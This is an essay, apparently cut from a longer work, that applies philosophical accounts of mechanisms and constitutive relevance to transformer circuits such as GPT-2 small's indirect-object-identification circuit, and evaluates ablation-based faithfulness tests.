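| There is a phenomenon that the mechanism is for | Machamer and colleagues; Glennan in 1996, 2002 and 2017; Woodward, as the mechanism's overall output | Nobody |
| The mechanism has parts (entities) | All of them | Nobody |
| Specific verbs name what the parts do | Machamer and colleagues | Glennan speaks of interactions in 1996 and 2002, and of both activities and interactions in 2017 |
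| The phenomenon depends on how the parts and activities are organized | Machamer and colleagues; Glennan in 2017; Woodward | Glennan leaves it implicit in "complex system" in 1996 and 2002 |
| The description states set-up and termination conditions | Machamer and colleagues | Glennan omits it |
| A complete description has productive continuity, with an activity for every arrow | Machamer and colleagues, who call a description with gaps a sketch | Glennan's definitions omit it |
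| The description bottoms out in entities and activities that the field accepts | Machamer and colleagues | Franklin-Hall rejects it as a solution to the problem of parts |
| The mechanism works regularly | Machamer and colleagues | Glennan omits it in 2017 |
| Direct causal laws govern the interactions | Glennan in 1996 | Machamer and colleagues and Woodward reject it; Glennan replaces it in 2002 |
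| Invariant generalizations describe how the parts behave or interact | Glennan in 2002; Woodward | Glennan omits it in 2017 |
| Parts have a reality apart from their place in the mechanism | Glennan in 1996 | Glennan weakens it to stability in 2002 |
| The rule for one part can change while the others stay the same (modularity) | Woodward | Glennan omits it in 2017 |

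## What must a description of a circuit contain to meet these requirements?

The requirements are easier to apply to a circuit whose discoverers said in detail what each part does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes such a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes, and they were unusually open about what they could not explain.

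### The phenomenon and its limits

In the example, the subject, John, appears twice and the indirect object, Mary, appears once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the mean logit difference was 3.56. It gave the indirect object a mean probability of only 49 per cent.

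*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the same model on the task. The two figures probably differ because a comparison between two names ignores whether the model prefers a third word, such as "the", while a stricter score counts prompts where it does as failures. The phenomenon that the circuit explains is therefore the model's preference for Mary over John, which is separate from the question of why the model expects a name at all.

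The behaviour also fails on some inputs. Since the circuit distinguishes the names by detecting which one repeats, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the other name as well should disrupt it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model predicted the subject over the other name on 23.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead. Wang and colleagues concede that a persistent person could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but its description did indicate what kind of sentence to try.

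The starting conditions are the prompt and the trained weights. The weights count as starting conditions for the same reason that Machamer and colleagues include the shape of an ion channel. The termination condition is the pair of logits for the two names at the last position.

### Parts, activities and organization

In the table, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, and layers count from 0. The positions refer to the example sentence.

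| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | writes the position of the first "John" |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | copies the name to the following position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | writes a pointer to the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
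| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | copies the name, raising its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → varies | takes over some of the copying if the Name Movers are disabled |

In the example sentence, Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position. Meanwhile, Previous Token Heads at "went" copy in the name just before it. In layers 5 and 6, Induction Heads at the second "John" match the current name to that copy, attend to "went", and add another pointer to the first "John".

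None of this information is yet at "to", where the model makes its prediction. The S-Inhibition Heads bring it there. At "to", they give the second "John" an average of 0.51 of their attention and copy over what the earlier heads wrote. The Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 compute their queries from the stream at "to", and the new information makes them attend less to "John". On average, they give 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object, "Mary", which they copy into the stream. The Negative Name Movers cancel part of this effect, and the final matrix turns the result into logits.

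Layer order in a transformer corresponds to time order in a cell, because a head can use only what earlier layers have written. Token position corresponds to location. If the S-Inhibition Heads were in layer 11, they could attend to the same word and write the same vector, but the Name Movers could not use it because they are in earlier layers. Similarly, a healthy neuron cannot signal to a neighbour that is too far away.

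Glennan's 2002 definition and Woodward's condition also call for generalizations about how changes in one part affect another. Wang and colleagues supply one for the S-Inhibition Heads. Their output contains a token signal, which specifies the name to avoid, and a position signal, which specifies the place to avoid. To separate them, the researchers patched in the heads' output from altered sentences. In some, they swapped the first two names, which reversed the position signal and left the token signal correct. In others, they replaced the names with random ones but kept the pattern of repetition. The results fit a simple sum:

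$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 when the signal names Mary instead of John. When only the position signal is reversed, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The mean error over all six combinations was 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. This is the kind of generalization Woodward meant, because it is approximate, holds in one model on one family of sentences, and correctly describes what happens under several interventions.

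### Where the description is still a sketch

Several arrows in this account still lack an activity. The most important gap concerns the S-Inhibition Heads. Nothing explains why a head at "to" attends to the second "John" rather than to "Mary" or "store". Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 affect the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, and suggest that these heads amplify the position signal. They list the attention pattern itself among the things they do not understand.

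The position signal is also only partly explained. Lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than an absolute position. But Wang and colleagues did not work out how an Induction Head writes this signal, since such heads normally copy the word they attend to, which here would mean promoting "went". They also say they lacked the time to check whether the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads match identical words and copy positions.

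The description leaves out the MLP layers and what they do. Disabling any single MLP after the first does little harm, but disabling all those after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which makes John more likely than the correct name. Some of these layers must therefore do something the task needs.

The Negative Name Movers have a clear activity, since they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to, but their role is unclear. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and so avoid heavy penalties when it is wrong. The Backup Name Movers have a role but no uniform activity. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary Name Movers; two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to the subject. When the Name Movers are removed, the backups compensate for them, and the logit difference falls by only 5 per cent, but how and why they do so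 is unclear.

The IOI description is a sketch by the standard of Machamer and colleagues. The steps from the S-Inhibition Heads' output to the logits are close to complete, and most of the gaps come earlier. These gaps don't count against the circuit under Glennan's minimal definition, which concerns what a mechanism is rather than how much anyone knows about it.

### Descriptions that fall short

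The statement "heads 9.9 and 10.0 matter for names" identifies two parts and vaguely indicates a phenomenon, but it describes no activity, no organization and no starting or ending point. It also doesn't distinguish head 9.9 from head 10.7, which matters just as much for names but pushes the answer the other way.

Longer descriptions can be just as empty. "Early heads process the names, middle heads represent the subject, and late heads integrate this information to produce the answer" gives every class of head a verb, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would contradict any of these claims. By contrast, Wang and colleagues were able to test "copies". They took the stream at a name, passed it through a Name Mover's value and output matrices as if the head had attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five in more than 95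 per cent of cases for all three heads, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Saying that the stream at the second "John" represents the position of the first is informative, but it describes only what a state is about. The description must also include an activity, in which some later head uses that state to change where it attends.

A description can also use a specific verb that is wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a summary of the circuit by the language model GPT-5, which says that the S-Inhibition Heads identify the subject and "actively suppress its logit". On Wang and colleagues' account, these heads lower the logit indirectly, by reducing other heads' attention to the subject. GPT-5's summary predicts that John's logit would rise if an experimenter held the Name Movers' attention fixed and then disabled the S-Inhibition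 Heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' account predicts that it would hardly change.

An adequate description of the same step would be longer: In sentences where only the subject's name repeats, heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 move information about that name's location and identity from its second occurrence to the last position. There, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 use this information in their queries, attend to the other name and copy it.

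### Induction heads

Induction heads are a mechanism that makes a model more likely to predict B after A if B followed A earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head cannot succeed by relying on which words usually go together.

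In small models without MLPs, the description of the circuit is nearly complete. Olsson and colleagues report that they could read the steps of the two-head circuit off the weights of a two-layer model. The induction head computes its keys from the part of the stream where the earlier head wrote information about A, and its value and output matrices copy B. So Saphra and Wiegreffe's complaint that the discovery leaves the start and end of the pathway unexplained applies mainly to larger models.

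There, Olsson and colleagues fall back on the behavioural definition, which names a part by what it does, so two heads that both count as induction heads may work differently. They saw evidence that some heads in GPT-2 produce the same behaviour in another way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of A and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to find B. Wang and colleagues looked for this alternative in the IOI circuit and found no significant effect.

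A description that leaves out detail is a schema if researchers can supply the detail, and a sketch if they can't yet. "Match the current token to an earlier one, then copy what followed" is a schema for the two-layer model. In Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model, a head that copies random sequences also sorts invented phrases by type, giving about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the head matches abstract features instead of exact tokens. Until someone shows how it does this, the same sentence is a sketch for that head.

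### Which units can serve as parts?

Heads are convenient parts because the network's designers built them in, but its computation may not divide up the same way. The token and position signals come from the same S-Inhibition Heads but have separate effects. Olsson and colleagues likewise find it useful to study where a head attends separately from what it copies.

Neurons are smaller, and Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that they often make poor units, because each performs a trivial calculation and looking at one alone doesn't show how it contributes to the network's behaviour. He also describes a case in which neurons worked well. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI studied how an image-recognition network detects curves. They grouped the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families and traced how simple edge detectors combine into line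 detectors and then curve detectors. They then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same plan, and its curve detectors closely resembled the originals. This would be hard to do from only a list of important components. Running the IOI circuit on its own is a weaker check, because the heads keep their trained weights, including whatever the researchers failed to understand about them.

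Another option is the subspace, a small set of directions in the stream through which one component can pass information to another. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes at one token and that later affect attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable pieces, and trace high attention scores to features that align in them. Both methods address the kind of gap that the S-Inhibition Heads leave, since they are meant to explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

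The most ambitious candidates are learned features. Rabiza describes earlier work at Anthropic that broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human judge who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained a replacement model that approximates the MLP layers with features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph with features as nodes and edges showing how strongly one feature affects another.

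Their introductory example is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the mechanism.

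Attribution graphs meet some of these requirements better than others. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the phenomenon is clear, but the graph doesn't show how regularly the mechanism works. "Error nodes" mark whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce, much as a biologist might write a question mark in a diagram. The edges give little detail about what the components do, since each one only promotes or inhibits. Most of the explanation comes from the labels that researchers attach to features, which they also group by hand into "supernodes". Lindsey and colleagues call the resulting diagrams subjective simplifications, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

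The original method, set out in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, also takes the model's attention patterns as given and replaces only the MLP layers with features. On an IOI prompt, such a graph would take as given that the Name Movers attend to "Mary", which is most of what the IOI circuit explains. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

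A feature of a replacement model is less clearly a part of the original model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the entities to be real, and a feature could be a convenient fiction that predicts well. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and rely on interventions in the original model. A success like the one with California is evidence that the corresponding direction in the activations does something in Claude, but not that the researchers drew the boundary around the feature in the right place.

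### Is there one correct decomposition?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the search for the right boundary rests on a mistake. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Interpretability researchers often talk of finding a network's "true" features, and are troubled when a larger set of learned features splits one feature into several. Williams and colleagues reply that biology has no privileged level either. A neuron's firing can be a single activity in one mechanism and the product of a mechanism of ion channels in another, and neither description is the real one.

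This gives interpretability researchers an answer to Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons, since dividing a transformer into four blocks of three layers would help almost nobody predict or control anything. Descriptions in terms of channels and neurons fit together because channels are parts of neurons. But if two sets of features cut across each other, nested levels do not reconcile them, because neither set consists of parts of the other. Researchers would then have to choose between the sets by usefulness alone, and an engineer who wants control might get a different list of parts from a scientist who wants to know how the model generalizes. Williams and colleagues accept this, but anyone who thinks that being a component is a fact about the network will reject it.

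They also note that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model and sometimes what that thing represents. A "Texas feature" could be a pattern of activation or the state of Texas. Only the pattern can be an entity in the mechanism, because only the pattern can affect a later layer. They also defend behavioural experiments, which some interpretability researchers treat as inferior to examining a model's internals, because one has to know the phenomenon before looking for its mechanism, and because unusual cases and characteristic errors can rule out algorithms. The sentences with two repeated names provided this kind of evidence about the IOI circuit.

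### Algorithms and where to stop

Wang and colleagues summarize the IOI circuit as an algorithm: identify all the names so far, remove any that are duplicated, and output the one that remains. The algorithm alone isn't a mechanistic description, because it contains no entities. It is close to what Machamer and colleagues call an impoverished description, one that lists only inputs, changes of state and outputs. In Rabiza's account, which follows the philosopher William Bechtel, researchers first break a task into operations (functional decomposition) and then find the parts that carry out each one (localization). Assigning the algorithm's steps to heads supplies the missing entities and makes it a candidate mechanism.

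Localization can also show that the algorithm was only approximately right. The earlier heads in the circuit locate the repeated name, and later ones steer attention away from it, but no head removes a name from a list. If both names repeat, the algorithm would remove both and have nothing left to output, whereas GPT-2 small still gives the right name the higher probability about three times in four.

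A stricter objection is that no neural network can be a mechanism, because it is a piece of mathematics. Rabiza considers a version of it. Mechanists such as Craver want a complete account of the relevant parts, and a network's definition omits the physical device that runs it. Rabiza replies that a functional description still constrains the hardware, which must be able to take on the right states and move between them, so the description is a mechanism sketch that deliberately leaves out the physical detail. He also argues that computing systems can be functional mechanisms even when they are purely mathematical. His example, from Gualtiero Piccinini, is a Turing machine that nobody has built, which has a tape and a processor with definite functions and an organization that explains what it computes.

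The first reply is sound, although Machamer and colleagues would call the result a schema, not a sketch. Engineers could supply the missing detail about chips and voltages whenever it was needed, whereas the gaps in the IOI circuit can't be filled on demand. The second reply goes further than the case requires, because Machamer and colleagues already allow that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once hardware runs it, and GPT-2 small runs on real machines.

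A description also needs a lowest level. Rabiza says that practical interests determine it, and that hardware becomes relevant in special cases, such as running a large model on a smartphone. For most circuit research, the natural lowest level is the network's arithmetic: matrix multiplication, addition and the softmax. These operations were known before anyone trained the model, whereas biologists had to discover ions and channels. The difficulty lies between the arithmetic and the behaviour, where verbs such as "copies" and "steers" must be specific enough to explain the behaviour and also reducible to the arithmetic. "Copies" meets this standard because the copying test uses only the head's own matrices, but "writes the position of the first John" doesn't yet meet it, because nobody has shown how the matrices do it.

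### Two checks on weights and operations

A page on the website Mechanistic Validity, *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, attempts to turn these philosophers' criteria into measurements. It names no author, so its proposals can only be judged on their merits. Its test is whether one can describe a circuit as organized entities and activities and verify the organization by experiment. On this view, one must show both that some heads affect the IOI behaviour and that they form a pipeline in which Name Movers receive information from S-Inhibition Heads, which in turn receive it from heads that detect duplicates.

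The first check looks for that pipeline in the weights. For a proposed connection from head A to head B, it computes

$$\text{Connection}(A \to B) = \frac{\lVert W_O^A W_Q^B \rVert_F}{\lVert W_O^A \rVert_F \, \lVert W_Q^B \rVert_F},$$

where $W_O^A$ is the matrix with which A writes to the stream, $W_Q^B$ is the one with which B forms its queries, and the double bars measure the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A high score means that A writes in directions from which B reads. According to the website, this establishes that the wiring exists, but not that the model uses it on any particular input.

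As written, the formula covers only connections through queries, such as the one from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers in the IOI circuit. Other connections in the circuit would need different matrices, because Previous Token Heads act on the Induction Heads' keys, and the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads act mainly on the S-Inhibition Heads' values. The score also needs a baseline, which the website does not give. In GPT-2 small, where the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64, two random matrices would score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. If one head wrote to exactly the 64 dimensions that another read from, and both used all of them equally, the score would still be only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.13.

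The second check, logic-gate analysis, tests whether a part performs the operation attributed to it. A head described as an AND gate should respond only when both of its conditions hold. According to the website, passing this test establishes the activity, but an ablation is needed to show that the behaviour depends on it. If two heads are strongly connected but one fails its gate test, the researcher has the wiring right but has misdescribed that head's operation.

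The idea is good, but one of the suggested tests needs correcting. Under that test, a head counts as a copying head if its value-output matrix has strong "rank-1 structure" aligned with the identity matrix. But a rank-one matrix outputs multiples of a single vector whatever its input, so such a head could not copy "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another. Wang and colleagues' test, which feeds in many names and counts how often the same name comes out, is a better measure of copying.

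## Which components belong to the mechanism, and which are background conditions?

An attention head can copy names and still have no part in indirect object identification. Nor is a head part of the mechanism just because the behaviour depends on it. A person whose heart stops can no longer do arithmetic, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of arithmetic. It is a background condition, because arithmetic needs it but it does none of the adding. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of a factory's power line, where cutting the line stops production even though it is not part of any manufacturing process. Similarly, wiping out the residual stream in a transformer's first layer spoils everything the model does.

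Wang and colleagues treated the MLP layers as background conditions for the IOI circuit. They left all of these layers running when they tested the circuit's 26 heads, although disabling the MLPs after the first makes GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name. A theory of which components belong to a mechanism should let us judge whether this was justified.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver proposed the best-known theory of constitutive relevance, his term for the relation that makes a part's activity a component of the mechanism, in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. His rule, mutual manipulability, combines two kinds of experiment. In a bottom-up experiment, the researcher stimulates or inhibits the part and sees whether the behaviour of the whole changes. In a top-down experiment, the researcher changes the behaviour, for instance by giving someone a task, and sees whether the part's activity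 changes. The part is a component if both experiments produce a change, and irrelevant if neither does.

Craver's own example of an exclusion is blood flow in the brain. It rises when people perform cognitive tasks, so the top-down experiment succeeds, but he rules it out because preventing the rise would not prevent anyone from performing the task. For the heart, the results are reversed. Stopping it prevents arithmetic, but asking someone to add 17 and 25 hardly changes how it beats. Hard sums do raise the heart rate a little, so even this case is not clear-cut. Strictly, the rule as just stated gives no answer when only one experiment works. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver sometimes offers the rule only as a sufficient condition for being a component, yet repeatedly excludes candidates for failing it.

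Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a more serious objection to the top-down half in 2016. Craver required ideal interventions in Woodward's sense, so an intervention on the whole must not affect the part except through the whole. But a person's arithmetic consists of what her neurons and other parts do, and nobody can change it without changing some of them directly. The intervention therefore always reaches the parts by a second route, which makes the ideal top-down experiment impossible. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, summarizes the charge as one of inconsistency, because Craver used a theory of causation to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal.

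### Causal betweenness

In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich answered by redescribing the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone taps it on the head. The components are whatever lies on the causal path from the tap to the retreat. This idea, causal betweenness, comes partly from Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018). The top-down experiment now consists of tapping the worm and recording its neurons. Since the tap comes before the neurons' activity and is not made up of it, an ideal intervention is possible again.

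Craver and colleagues give four conditions that together are enough to show that something is a component. The table applies them to the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name.

| Condition | What it would require of the S-Inhibition Heads |
|---|---|
| Inhibiting the part while supplying the input alters or prevents the output | Replacing the heads' output on the Mary-and-John sentence weakens or reverses the preference for "Mary" |
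| Stimulating the part brings about the output | Copying their output from that sentence into a run with three different names makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John" |
| Supplying the input, and getting the output, brings about the part's activity | On the normal sentence, the heads attend from "to" to the second "John" |
| The activity in the first two experiments is of the same kind as in the third, and in an overlapping range | The experimenter uses values that the heads take on similar sentences |

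Wang and colleagues nearly met the first, third and fourth conditions. They reversed the model's preference using values from real runs, and they saw the heads attend to the second "John" on normal sentences. The last condition is also a reason to distrust experiments that steer a model with a vector many times larger than any it produces itself.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because some obvious components do not meet them. Removing one kidney does not disturb the concentration of the blood, since the other compensates. The Name Movers also fail the conditions because they have backups. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails them because nobody can stimulate a bracket so that the bicycle moves. Craver and colleagues count both the kidney and the bracket as components.

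The bracket example makes it harder to justify excluding the heart. Making the heart beat faster doesn't produce the answer to a sum, so the heart fails the same condition as the bracket, but this failure can't exclude the heart if it doesn't exclude the bracket. Craver and colleagues could reply that the heart does not lie between the question and the answer, because it beats in nearly the same way whatever the question is. But the bracket also stays much the same while someone pedals. This problem is an instance of Baumgartner and Casini's general complaint that the four conditions can identify components but never non-components, and so cannot mark a mechanism's boundary.

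Baumgartner and Casini also object that supplying an input does not change the phenomenon. The phenomenon is the way taps lead to retreats, and changing that would require rewiring the worm. The counterpart in a network is retraining. Mechanistic Validity suggests training a model until it can no longer identify indirect objects, then checking whether the Name Movers have lost their ability to copy. According to the website, constitutive relevance requires this test, although researchers rarely run it. The 2021 version of constitutive relevance does not require it, and the result would be hard to interpret. Retraining might remove the behaviour by altering only the S-Inhibition Heads. The Name Movers would then copy as well as before, even though they were components of the original mechanism.

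### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

Circuit researchers mostly test whole sets of components. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without it. It is minimal if it has no redundant members. These criteria resemble one of the rivals to Craver's theory of components that Kaiser reviews in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*. On that theory, a component is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for the phenomenon. For a circuit, this means that no head produces the behaviour alone, all the heads together produce it, none is redundant, and another set might have produced it too. Kaiser notes that the theory has trouble excluding mere correlates. Ablation helps exclude them, because removing a correlate that affects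 nothing downstream doesn't change the behaviour.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, state a common version of minimality as

$$F(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > F(M, C)\quad\text{for every component } k \text{ in } C,$$

where $F$ measures the gap between the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and $C \setminus \{k\}$ is the circuit without $k$. A pair of kidneys fails this test, because removing either one leaves the gap where it was. Wang and colleagues used a more forgiving version. They looked for some other set of components such that, once that set was gone, removing $k$ made a significant difference. With one kidney out, the other matters a great deal. The cost is that somebody has to search through many possible sets.

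The inequality also counts any increase in the gap, however tiny, so it needs a threshold. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues set one in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They added a random path to a circuit, removed an edge from that path, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this thousands of times to learn how much a presumably useless edge affects the score. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than that.

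They paired this with two other strict tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the model to have about the same chance of outperforming each other on a random prompt. The independence test requires the model's performance with the circuit knocked out to be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. If the two scores still rise and fall together, the circuit has left out something that carries information about the task.

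Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two belonged to tiny transformers that a program had compiled from written instructions, so the right answer was known, and these did well. The four others came from trained models:

- The induction circuit passed minimality and independence.
- The docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, passed minimality only.
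- The IOI circuit passed none of the three.
- Nor did the greater-than circuit, with which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

Removing about 20 per cent of the edges in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, or half of those in the greater-than circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness. The two circuits that performed best came from toy models.

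Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a circuit passes when the data do not show a difference, which can also happen when there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

They also ran easier tests against random circuits, and the published circuits did much better on these. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. When they knocked circuits out, however, replacing every activation in the model did less damage to these two tasks than replacing only the circuit's activations. They had taken the replacement values from a similar prompt with key words changed. Replacing everything amounts to running the model on that other prompt, and a mixture of two runs may be more disruptive than either. The anomaly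 disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation). The size of the damage is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a component belongs to the mechanism.

### Specificity

A random baseline shows that a circuit matters more than an arbitrary set of components. It doesn't show that the circuit matters to this task in particular, since a set of heads that every task uses would also beat the baseline. To test for this specificity, Mechanistic Validity borrows double dissociation from neuropsychology. If damage to one brain region impairs speech but not vision, and damage to another impairs vision but not speech, neither region can be just a general resource that both abilities need. In the analogous experiment, researchers would ablate the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit in turn and measure both tasks each time. With more circuits, the results form a grid,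 and the largest effects should lie on the diagonal, where each circuit is paired with its own task. According to the website, researchers seldom measure the off-diagonal cells.

The grid would identify a background condition such as the heart, but it would also exclude some genuine components. Mechanists accept that one part can work in several mechanisms. Kaiser's example is the ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes, which occur in many mechanisms in different organisms. Induction heads belong to the IOI circuit but also do other work, so ablating them should damage several tasks. A large effect off the diagonal is a reason to examine a component more closely, but it doesn't show that it is background. Researchers need separate tests to check whether the component does what they claim.

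Mechanistic Validity lists specificity alongside necessity, sufficiency, consistency across prompts and models, and control for collateral damage. It also calls for a baseline of random components of equal size, at least two measures of behaviour, and a statement of the ablation method. Lan and colleagues recommend similar checks, including running the same method on random models or scrambled labels to see whether it still finds a "circuit". They warn that a study can satisfy every item on any such list and still be wrong. The checklist would not settle the case of the MLPs either, because it has no rule for which components the experimenter may leave running.

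### How ablation separates components from background

In practice, which components count as part of the mechanism often depends on the choice of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and then varied the procedure on the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated the heads outside that circuit, keeping track of word positions, and recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead of whole heads, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median recovery rose well above 100 per cent. Some other combinations gave scores below zero.

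Even the order of the arithmetic affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher figure. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's average is 98 per cent of the model's, but its percentages on the two prompts are 75 and 1,000, which average 538. On real prompts, the middle half of these percentages could span as much as 50 points, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ widely from it on many individual prompts.

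Some of this variation is measurement noise, but some depends on what the circuit is for. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a compiled model that computes, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies information about position, which is the same for every input. Under resample ablation, the replacement value contains the same information, so removing the connection does no harm and the circuit excludes it. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Neither result is a mistake, because the connection's status depends on the phenomenon being explained. It is a component if the phenomenon includes working out positions, and a background condition if the phenomenon is how the proportion depends on the characters, with positions given.

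Mean and resample ablation treat whatever stays constant across the reference prompts as background. In the IOI experiments, those prompts are sentences with three different names, and all of them call for a name at the end. The ablations therefore leave in place whatever makes GPT-2 small expect a name. Miller and colleagues advise researchers who want to include this step in the circuit to use zero ablation.

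Some philosophers infer from such cases that mechanisms have no boundaries of their own, only those that scientists impose to suit their interests. In the realist reply that Kaiser sets out, scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it fully, the world determines what belongs to its mechanism. This reply fits the compiled model well. It also requires a fuller specification than "the IOI task", one that includes what the prompts are compared with.

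On this view, Wang and colleagues could justifiably treat the expectation of a name as a background condition, because they asked why the model prefers Mary to John. But disabling the later MLPs changes the choice between the two names, which is the phenomenon they were explaining. Unless this happens because disabling them disrupts the model generally, some of the later MLPs are components of the mechanism that the proposed circuit omits.

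### Circuits that get only the right answers

A specification should also cover what happens when the model is wrong. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They split prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong, and counted how often a circuit made the same choice as the model in each group. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as matching only if it gave the same wrong answer.

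GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right but only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong, yet the circuit's faithfulness score was 0.956. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4 and 41.7 per cent of the errors. Because errors are so rare, overall agreement barely reflects whether a circuit reproduces them. A rule that always named the indirect object would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of prompts, slightly more than the published circuit's 98.8 per cent.

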